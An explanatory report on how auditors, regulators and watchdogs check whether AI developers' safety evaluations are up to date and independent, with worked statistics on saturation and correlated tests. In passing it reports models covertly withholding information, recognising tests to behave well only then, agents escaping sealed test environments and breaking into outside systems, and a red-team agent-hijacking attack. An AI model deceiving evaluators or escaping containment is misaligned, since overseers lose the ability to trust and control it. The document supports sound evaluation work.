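# Checking whether AI developers run up-to-date and independent safety evaluations

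## What outside assessors check, and who they are

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful, or whether its safeguards work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, run these tests before releasing a model and base the release decision partly on the results. Outsiders also run tests, and some judge the developer's own testing. Anyone in this second group is an external assessor, whether an auditor, evaluator, regulator, insurer or watchdog.

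### What a safety evaluation looks like

Usually the tester gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure capability. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes "capture the flag" hacking puzzles in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and gives the model software tools and a routine for recovering from errors. The model then works through the steps alone. Scoring is automatic, since the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. A high score is worrying because a model that captures difficult flags might also help someone break into a real network.

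A behaviour test measures what a model does when it has a choice. OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research built simulated situations to detect "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of covert actions for its o3 model was 13%. The rate fell to 0.4% after the researchers trained a version of o3 to read and reason about a written rule against scheming before acting. OpenAI warned that models were getting better at recognising evaluations, and that a model that recognises one may behave well only during the test.

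Outside assessors test safeguards by attacking them. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, worked with OpenAI to red-team ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. In red-teaming, experts deliberately try to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. CAISI's team found two security holes and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The team then combined the holes with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time, as OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. If the testers had stopped after their first look, OpenAI would have received a reassuring result while its product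 remained vulnerable.

Developers use the results to fix a model, then test it again, and repeat this before deciding whether to release it, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR. If a model proves very good at hacking or biology, the developer may make it decline certain requests from the general public. If the model lies, or does things nobody assigned to it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. These decisions work better if someone sets beforehand which result would be too high. The AI Security Institute uses the term "capability threshold" for an ability that signals potentially severe risk and should trigger some protective action. A model "passes" a capability test by staying under the threshold. The developer then reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, the document it publishes with the model, but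 often gives few details of how it got the numbers.

Passing a safety evaluation is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The tester may have missed some of what the model can do, since better instructions, extra training or added software tools can all raise its score. Before it took its present name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. Researchers who spoke to NPR in 2026 had similar doubts. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make results informative about anything beyond the specific settings of the test. But he also saw fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

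### Testing the model and checking the testing

Outside assessors may test whether a model can do a harmful thing, or check whether the developer's tests would have revealed that ability if the model had it. The same organisation often does both jobs, and people tend to use the word "evaluator" for both, but a model may lack the ability even when the developer's tests would have failed to detect it.

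Suppose a developer releases a model in June and lists four evaluations in the system card, all of which the model passed. The first is a set of hacking tasks, which the developer ran in February on an earlier version that couldn't search the web or run its own code. The June version can do both. The next two measure how much help the model gives with biological weapons. The developer ran one and a contractor ran the other, but the contractor used the developer's questions and its automatic grader, which marks long correct answers as wrong. The fourth tests the model's safeguards with two hundred "jailbreak" prompts, which are worded to trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. The prompts are all more than a year old, and the developer has since trained the model to refuse those exact prompts.

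The four passes give almost no reason to think the June model is harmless, though it may be. Nobody lied, and anyone who repeated the tests exactly as the developer and the contractor ran them would get four passes again. An assessor can find the problem by asking about dates, versions, questions and graders, without prompting the model.

There are few examples of this checking so far. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026) reviewed an argument in a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about the danger of its models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public version of the report. The research nonprofit Transluce has taken on a similar task at OpenAI. It will review OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as they should, and identify what is missing or could be improved, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI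 safety agreement with four firms*.

### The events of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents got into real computer systems while being tested. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and then entered outside organisations' systems. Agents from leading developers also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). The developers' testing practices failed as much as the models did, because the developers had designed the experiments and were responsible for containing them. ITPro reported that California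 later sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff, systems and records. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, and on 29 September executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. In October Anthropic announced that it had begun with a team from METR. On 16 November OpenAI named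 Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Many safety researchers thought the terms were far narrower than Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### The assessors and their means

The AI Security Institute and CAISI are government institutes that test models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release. They can draw on national security information that no private evaluator holds. The AI Security Institute described a plan to work in tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If these turn up something worrying, the institute moves on to manual work and some expert red-teaming. Serious cases get several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps a human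 uplift study, which compares people who have the AI's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Neither institute needs to wait for a developer's system card, but because the agreements are voluntary, the developer still decides whether to give access.

Most of the other testing falls to small nonprofits, for which skilled people seem scarcer than money for now. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, when TIME published *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, when CNBC reported on the field. Its funding has grown much faster. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), it told donors that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million from the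 previous six months, though these may cover several years and so aren't directly comparable with the 2024 contributions.

METR is funded by donors including foundations and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute also funds it. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and has acknowledged in a published disclosure that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

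METR's access to AI developers has widened within a year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the working text that a model produces on the way to an answer. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concluded from this exercise that, for the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, periodically assessing a whole company looked much more promising than assessing one model on the day of its public release. Six METR employees now have hardware, office space and system access at Anthropic roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information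 or the model's architecture. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Other nonprofits specialise. SecureBio measures what models can do in biology. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

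Commercial evaluators range from start-ups to one of the world's largest consultancies. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic pays for that work, and Accenture also has a separate business with Anthropic that promotes Anthropic's tools to companies, which creates a potential conflict of interest.

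Regulators, unlike evaluators, can compel developers to cooperate where a statute gives them the power, but few have the staff to examine tests themselves. Founders Pledge, which steers donations to charities, says that the European Union's AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce the safety standards in its charge and that nonprofits have stepped in. It makes this claim in an appeal for donations, so it has reason to stress the gap. The grants it lists are modest: $500,000 for FAR.AI to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, and $200,000 for a six-month task force at Apart Research on the same subject. California is instead building up a supply of private assessors. Its governor signed one law in September 2026 on standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems against safety standards, and another creating a registry of evaluators,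 as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

An insurer has no right to enter a developer's premises, but it can ask to see test records before it sells a policy, and it can charge more or refuse cover if they don't satisfy it. Watchdogs, meaning campaign groups, academics and journalists, have the least access and rely on public information, which is sometimes enough. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary disclosure standard with questions about working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR learned from one such disclosure that SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but had received four. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

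With numbers like these, no outside body can redo all of a frontier developer's testing, and most cannot repeat even part of it. But they can all check whether the tests a developer already relies on are up to date and whether several of them are independent, though how well they can do this depends on their access. An evaluation goes out of date when the test has lost its value, or when the model, its use or the known attacks have changed since someone ran it, as happened to the hacking tasks and the old jailbreak prompts in the June release. Tests are independent when they are unlikely to fail for the same reason, because they differ in evaluator, method, test items, access or funding. Having different evaluators did not make the two biology tests independent, because one faulty grader spoiled both.

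## Deciding whether an evaluation is out of date

An evaluation can go out of date because the test is no longer useful or because a sound result no longer applies. The June release in the earlier example had both problems. The developer would have to write new jailbreak prompts because the old ones were no longer useful, but it could rerun the hacking tasks, which were still good, on the version it released.

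To tell these failures apart, an assessor needs the test items, the results for each item, the date of each run, and the model version and tools the tester used.

| What has gone wrong | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The test is saturated | The leading models score alike, close to the best score anyone has reached | Compare the gaps between models with the margin of error |
| Test items have leaked | The model does much better on published items than on new ones of the same kind | Write new items and run both sets |
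| The scoring is wrong | Experts disagree with the grader, or every strong model fails the same items | Have experts re-mark a sample |
| The task is obsolete | Nobody would now try to cause the harm in the way the test assumes | Ask specialists how someone would go about it today |
| The model has changed | The tested version is older than the released one | Compare version records and rerun a sample of the test |
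| The tools have changed | The product can browse, run code or work for longer than the tested system could | Rerun the test with the product's tools |
| The users have changed | The developer tested for a few trusted customers and then opened the model to the public | Compare the users the test assumed with the actual ones |
| Attacks have improved | Someone has published a new jailbreak since the test | Try it on the current safeguards |

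The check for leaked items is easy to get wrong because new items may be harder than the old ones, in which case a model will do worse on them even if it has seen neither set. To test for this, evaluators can run both sets on an older model whose training ended before the test came out. If that model's score falls just as far, the new items are harder and the drop is not evidence of leaks.

Rerunning a sample of the tasks takes little effort. If the released version solves several tasks that the tested version failed, the old result is out of date and the developer should repeat the whole test. If both versions solve the same tasks, that is weaker evidence that the old result still holds, because a small sample can easily miss a new ability.

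### Grounds for retiring a test

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) gives seven reasons to retire a benchmark, including saturation, contamination (where a model has memorised leaked items) and statistical bias. An example of statistical bias is a test for spotting suspicious activity in which 95 of the 100 items are harmless. A model that answers "harmless" every time scores 95% without spotting any suspicious activity.

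Their fourth reason is a high rate of errors in the answer key. They cite a review that found errors in 6.49% of all questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, but in 57% of the virology questions analysed. Anyone using MMLU to judge a model's knowledge of viruses would have been badly misled, and would have had little warning from the overall error rate.

The other three reasons concern the world outside the test. The task may be obsolete, because models have solved it or nobody cares about it any more. An assumption behind the test may have failed. For example, the "needle in a haystack" test asks a model to find a single fact in a long text, but many real applications require a model to find several facts and reason over them. Finally, the meaning of the labels may have drifted, a particular danger for tests on topics like hate speech, where the words and targets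 keep changing.

San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds for their criteria. They compare them to case law, in which precedents accumulate, so two assessors could apply the list to the same benchmark and disagree. They say a benchmark's maintainer can remove leaked items, rebalance a lopsided set, or correct a few wrong answers, but an obsolete task or a false assumption usually means giving up the whole test.

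San Joaquin and colleagues propose that whoever retires a benchmark should publish a report that gives the reasons, suggests a replacement and explains how to interpret models' existing scores. For safety evaluations, the explanation of existing scores matters most, because a developer may have relied on those scores when releasing a model. Government agencies or industry panels could also retire benchmarks, subject to appeal, because some benchmarks no longer have a maintainer. The European Union's AI Office, for example, could keep a list of retired tests for dangerous capabilities and set a deadline for developers to update their model cards. San Joaquin and colleagues doubt that developers would retire tests unprompted, since a developer has little reason to retire a test that makes its models look good.

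### Saturation and age

Saturation is the easiest of these faults to measure, because the scores are usually public. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart by their scores and those scores are near the highest any model has reached. If the top models score alike but low, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

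To measure this, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores on each benchmark by the gap's standard error, which is how much the gap would typically vary by chance alone. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division. The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. They treated an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

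Suppose a test has 400 items, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 91%. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of items, here 20, in place of the full number, so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. That gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points, an R of 0.5 and a high index of 0.78. With all 400 items, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the index would be below 0.01, in their lowest category. When they used the full number of items on their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count of saturated benchmarks.

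One study found that 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, with 14 rated very high. Most of the 60 measure general abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, so the result isn't an estimate of the share of safety tests that are saturated.

The evidence on age is mixed. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. But when Akhtar and colleagues put age into a statistical model together with other properties, such as the number of test items and how the authors had built the test, age and size were the most consistent predictors. They concluded that older benchmarks do tend to be more saturated. (Some of the effect of size is built in, because a larger test gets a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same gap.)

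An assessor who accepts their conclusion still can't learn much from a test's date. More than two-fifths of the newest benchmarks had already saturated, and nearly half of the oldest had not. Age is a reason to check a test's scores, but it can't replace checking them. A rule that retired every test after two years would discard many good tests and keep many bad ones.

Keeping the test items secret didn't seem to help either, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to be sure.

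What a saturated test shows about safety depends on what it measures. If every leading model can do nearly all the tasks in a test of dangerous biology, the test can't show which model is more dangerous, but a developer can no longer use it to argue that its model is harmless. If every leading model refuses nearly all the prompts in a jailbreak test, the safeguards may have improved, or the developers may have trained on the prompts, and the score alone can't show which. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) similarly says that, for benchmarks in general, saturation weakens conclusions from small differences in score but doesn't prove that a test is invalid.

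### Who keeps safety benchmarks up to date

Usually nobody decides whether an evaluation is out of date, judging by the few people who have spoken about it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*, and only one regularly updated his. He assumes that AI companies will collect any prompt he publishes and train on it, so he estimates an "expiration date" for each dataset. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. One of them had meant to but never found out whether anyone was using his benchmark. Another, who works on mental health, would have needed new data that was hard to get.

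Interviews with five people, most of them from the researchers' own network, can't establish how common this is, but the reasons they gave are believable. The interviewees who worked in industry also said they didn't use published benchmarks at all for their own safety decisions. They used red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which change constantly and which outsiders rarely see. The tests that outsiders can inspect may therefore be the least maintained.

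*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018 and classed the code repositories of 137 of them as stale, along with 96 of the datasets on Hugging Face. A test can keep working for years after its files were last edited, but this neglect suggests that an assessor shouldn't expect a notice when a test stops working. Li and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark.

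MLCommons, a nonprofit that produces industry benchmarks, is trying to keep its safety benchmark, AILuminate, up to date. The first version had 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps the prompts private and holds some in reserve. Under a system it is building during 2026, it will replace a prompt when the prompt no longer distinguishes between models, nearly every model passes it, or its results begin to duplicate those of other prompts. The method comes from school and medical exams, where statisticians use many people's answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. After each replacement, MLCommons will recheck the balance of the whole set and commission more prompts for any hazard that has too few left.

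The timing depends on measurements rather than the calendar, which fits the evidence on age. However, MLCommons is describing its own unfinished product. Replacing prompts also makes scores from different years harder to compare, so an assessor should record which version of the prompts a developer used.

### Two withdrawn coding tests

In 2026 OpenAI audited two prominent coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew its support for both. Neither measures safety, but the audits matter to anyone who relies on automatic grading. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes a fix for a real, reported software bug, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that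 everyone has been competing on*. Those 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of its problems were faulty.

OpenAI also concluded that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training, as Akhtar and colleagues note. Faulty tests make a model look worse than it is, while leaked answers make it look better, so nobody could correct the published scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

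In a test of dangerous capability, a grader that rejects correct answers makes the model look safer than it is. The biology grader in the June example did this. OpenAI found its faulty tests by studying the problems that models kept failing. That is a sensible place to begin, but an auditor should also re-mark some passes, because checking only the failures will miss items on which the grader accepts wrong answers.

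### Calendar rules and event rules

Even a good test has to be run again when the system changes. The simplest rule requires developers to retest at a fixed interval, say every six months, whether or not anything has changed. Laws that require periodic audits work this way. An outsider can check compliance from the date of the last test, and the developer doesn't get to decide whether a change was important. Regular retesting also catches the combined effect of small updates that didn't seem worth a retest individually. But a model can change a great deal before the next test is due, and retesting a model that hasn't changed may be unnecessary.

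The length of tasks that models can complete gives some idea of how much can change between evaluations. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that the horizon doubles about every four months when the required success rate is 80%. At that pace, if a developer's best model had a one-hour horizon at one annual audit, its best model would have a horizon of about 2.8 hours six months later and eight hours at the next audit.

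This growth comes from new models and new versions. A model that its developer hasn't changed doesn't gain a longer horizon, though users may find better ways to use it. The pace is also uncertain. If the doubling time were seven months, the horizon would grow by a factor of only 1.8 in six months and 3.3 in a year. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An eightfold longer horizon also doesn't mean eightfold greater danger, because METR's measure is very weak evidence of whether a model will give useful advice on a virus or whether its safeguards will stop a new jailbreak.

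Still, the arithmetic can help a developer decide how early a warning should come. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks, sets "alert thresholds" so that a model triggers a warning before it can reach a dangerous level between two assessments. Suppose the dangerous level were the ability to complete eight-hour hacking tasks, and the next assessment were six months away. If the length of task the model could complete doubled every four months, the alert would have to trigger at tasks of about 2.8 hours. An alert at six-hour tasks would come less than two months before the model reached the dangerous level.

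An event rule requires a retest when something specific happens, such as a new model version, a new tool, a wider release or a newly published attack. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might have reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own rules (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It ran more evaluations and concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). If OpenAI had tested only every six months, it could have missed that Astra had become a critical risk.

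An incident can also make an evaluation out of date. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI rebuilt the systems that confine its models during training and cut them off from the live internet. This immediately made any earlier test of that confinement out of date. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

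The weakness of event rules is that someone, usually the developer, has to decide whether an event has occurred. It therefore seems best to retest after any event on a written list, and also after a fixed number of months even if no listed event has occurred. The same applies to an auditor's findings, which expire when the practices the auditor examined change.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

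OpenAI ties its retesting mainly to releases. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring the most dangerous capabilities "during each covered deployment", meaning each release that the framework applies to. Because OpenAI releases models so often, it relies on quick tests that it can repeat each time, and on "periodic deeper dives" to confirm that the quick tests still work. An assessor should ask when OpenAI last did a deeper check, since even a dozen recent runs of a quick test are weak evidence if nobody has confirmed for a year that the test still works.

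In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. In November OpenAI described a three-stage process in which a model moves from research to use by employees and then to outside customers. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model moves on. OpenAI can therefore run new tests on a model well before anyone outside the company uses it.

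Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to be a set of "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would add a certain safeguard or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that version 3.0, which took over in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. The policy is now organised around risk reports and safety roadmaps, so an assessor should compare the date of the latest risk report with the date of the newest model. The assessor should also ask what would require Anthropic to run its tests again between reports, and which document contains that requirement. Anthropic has a separate, thinner framework written to comply with California law, and according to Gallagher only that one is legally binding.

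Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. But the same pressure applies earlier, when a developer decides whether an update is big enough to need new tests, and it might make the developer reluctant to retest.

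### Did Google's old tests cover the new Deep Think?

In February 2026, Google had to decide whether its safety evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro was out of date. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, assessed the model under the company's safety framework. On 12 February, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

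Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), then in force, committed Google to reassessing a later version of a model if it had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher was writing, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run further safety tests, which had shown that the update was safe to release. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this as a sign that the new Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model.

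Google's first answer has some merit. If Deep Think was the same model with more time to reason, tests that had already given Gemini 3 Pro plenty of time and help might well have covered it, and according to its framework, Google tries to test models this way. Part of the jump in score probably came from comparing a slow mode with a fast one, so the update should be compared with the previous Deep Think instead. A model can also become much better at puzzles without becoming better at helping someone build a weapon.

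But the framework required Google to look again after a material increase in performance, even if the gain hadn't been shown to be dangerous. This gain seems clearly large enough to count. It also extended beyond puzzles. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* reports gold-medal-level results on the theory problems of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, and chemical weapons are among the risks the framework covers. Google had also documented an earlier Deep Think separately, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*.

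Gallagher's claim about a secret new model is less certain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that the new model significantly outperforms Gemini 3 Pro in reasoning, and the timing fits the claim. But neither proves which model Deep Think was using on 12 February. An assessor with access to Google's version records could settle this quickly. The case for retesting doesn't depend on the answer, because a large enough gain triggered the rule whichever model produced it.

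So the November tests were not enough by themselves. Whether Google broke its own retesting clause depends on the additional evaluations it mentioned in its second answer. If Google ran them on the system it released, and they covered the risks in the framework, then it met the clause's requirement to conduct an assessment. Anyone checking this would need the dates and results of those evaluations, the exact version Google tested, and how long that version was given to reason.

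Google changed the rule in April, possibly for reasons unrelated to Deep Think. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, still the newest on its list in late July, a gain in performance no longer triggers a full reassessment by itself. Google must also believe that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The new version does commit Google to looking for material changes in capability after post-training runs (rounds of training that follow a model's initial training), and Google may use short versions of its danger tests to do so.

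The added condition will save Google from repeating expensive tests after harmless improvements, but it also gives the company more discretion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, concluded that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. If the Deep Think update came out today, Google could accept that performance had risen sharply and still decide that the old assessment was good enough. An assessor would then have to ask for the reasons Google recorded at the time and the results of any short tests that supported them.

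## Counting how many independent evaluations there are

A developer that tests the exact version it is about to release and lists ten passes for the same hazard may have only one or two independent evaluations. If all ten tests used the same faulty grader, they will all be wrong for the same reason, and the other nine passes add no evidence to the first.

An assessor has to count evaluations separately for each hazard, because a good hacking test can't make up for a bad biology test. Ten passes on ten different hazards may be valuable, but they provide only one evaluation of each hazard.

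### How tests come to share an error

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both companies' reports are useful here because they cover problems with the tests as well as the findings.

Two tests from the same evaluator can share its assumptions about what a dangerous model would do. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) wrote in Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, that no single research team could explore every worthwhile idea for a test scenario.

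Evaluators that use the same test items can make the same errors. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that red-teamers had devised against particular OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude models did very well on it. OpenAI (2025) said it had expected this, since the conversations targeted its own models' weaknesses, and warned that other models might have weaknesses the test didn't cover. A second evaluator using the same conversations would also have missed any such weaknesses.

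How evaluators draw out a model's abilities matters too. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a scaffold it had built for Claude. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and passes messages back and forth. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6% of transcripts, usually by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. A model that misuses its tools will look less capable than it is in every test that uses the same scaffold. In the other direction, the AI Security Institute warns that evaluators will overestimate a model if they refine their prompts on the same tasks they later use to score it, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart.

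OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and an automatic grader gave the Claude models slightly lower marks than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the supposed failures, OpenAI concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the gap. In one case, the models were asked how a landlord could politely conceal discrimination. Claude Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants instead, which was at least as good an answer, but the grader failed it. The grader often missed refusals that were tactful rather than blunt, and it would have made the same mistake with anyone else's questions.

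Evaluators who see only what the developer shows them can share a blind spot even if their methods differ. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 allow it to choose which staff Apollo Research may speak to, and to withhold information for reasons such as security. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. If OpenAI withheld the same evidence from both, neither could correct the other.

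Finally, evaluations can be linked through a shared funder. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces shared donors, staff and board members among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. The paper documents these ties but doesn't identify any error they have caused. A shared donor seems unlikely to make two teams misread the same transcript. It could more easily affect which hazards teams study, so that every team neglects a danger its donors don't worry about.

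A model that recognises when someone is testing it can also bias all the tests together, whoever runs them.

### What correlated tests are worth

The correlation between two tests' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the tests always err together. Suppose n tests measure the same ability, each is about equally accurate, and every pair has the same correlation r. If r is 0, the errors tend to cancel, and the variance of the average (a measure of how far it typically strays from the truth) is 1/n of the variance of a single test. If r is higher, less cancels, and the variance is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of a single test's. To find how many independent tests would give an equally accurate average, set that fraction equal to 1/m and solve for m:

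m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the effective number of tests. For five tests with a correlation of 0.6, it is 5/3.4, or about 1.5.

| Correlation between errors | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests | Most that any number of tests can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

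At a correlation of 0.6, a developer that doubles its tests from five to ten gains almost nothing. Adding one test with unrelated errors to the original five would raise the effective number from 1.5 to about 2.5, as long as the assessor gave it more weight than each of the others. In a plain average of all six, the effective number would be 2.

The correlation in this formula is between the tests' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their scores. Two good hacking tests should agree about which models are better at hacking, so similar scores don't show that the tests are redundant. Checking whether the tests are wrong together requires knowing the right answer. One way would be to train several models to have a hidden ability, give them to different evaluators, and record who fails to find it. Nobody appears to have published a value of r for safety tests, so the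 0.6 is only an illustration.

Real tests are also rarely equally accurate or equally correlated, and some don't measure quite the same thing. If every test understates an ability by ten points, the average will be ten points too low no matter how many tests there are.

### When every test misses the same hazard

An average is useful for estimating a score, but before a release, an assessor usually wants to know whether at least one test would have detected a dangerous ability if the model had it.

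Suppose three tests each miss a hazard 30% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Now suppose a shared cause, such as a poor scaffold, makes all three miss it 15% of the time, while each test's overall miss rate stays at 30%. When the shared cause is absent, each test must then independently miss the hazard about 17.6% of the time (0.15/0.85). All three therefore miss it about 15.5% of the time (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176³), nearly six times as often as if they were fully independent.

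A fourth test with the same weakness would lower the figure only to 15.1%, while one that also missed 30% of the time but couldn't be affected by the shared cause would lower it to 4.6%.

The difference also affects how worried someone should be after the model passes three tests. Suppose they thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the model had the ability, and the tests never raise false alarms. Three independent passes would lower that chance to 0.3%, while three passes with the shared cause would lower it only to 1.7%.

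This calculation assumes that the shared cause either makes every test miss the hazard or has no effect, and that all other misses are independent. In practice, a poor scaffold might only make the ability harder to find. The 30% and 15% are invented, and a developer would find it hard to supply real figures because it would need to know about hazards its tests had missed. Whatever the real figures are, adding more of these tests can't bring the chance of missing the hazard below the chance that the shared cause makes them all miss it, which is 15% here.

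### How much the set-up can change a result

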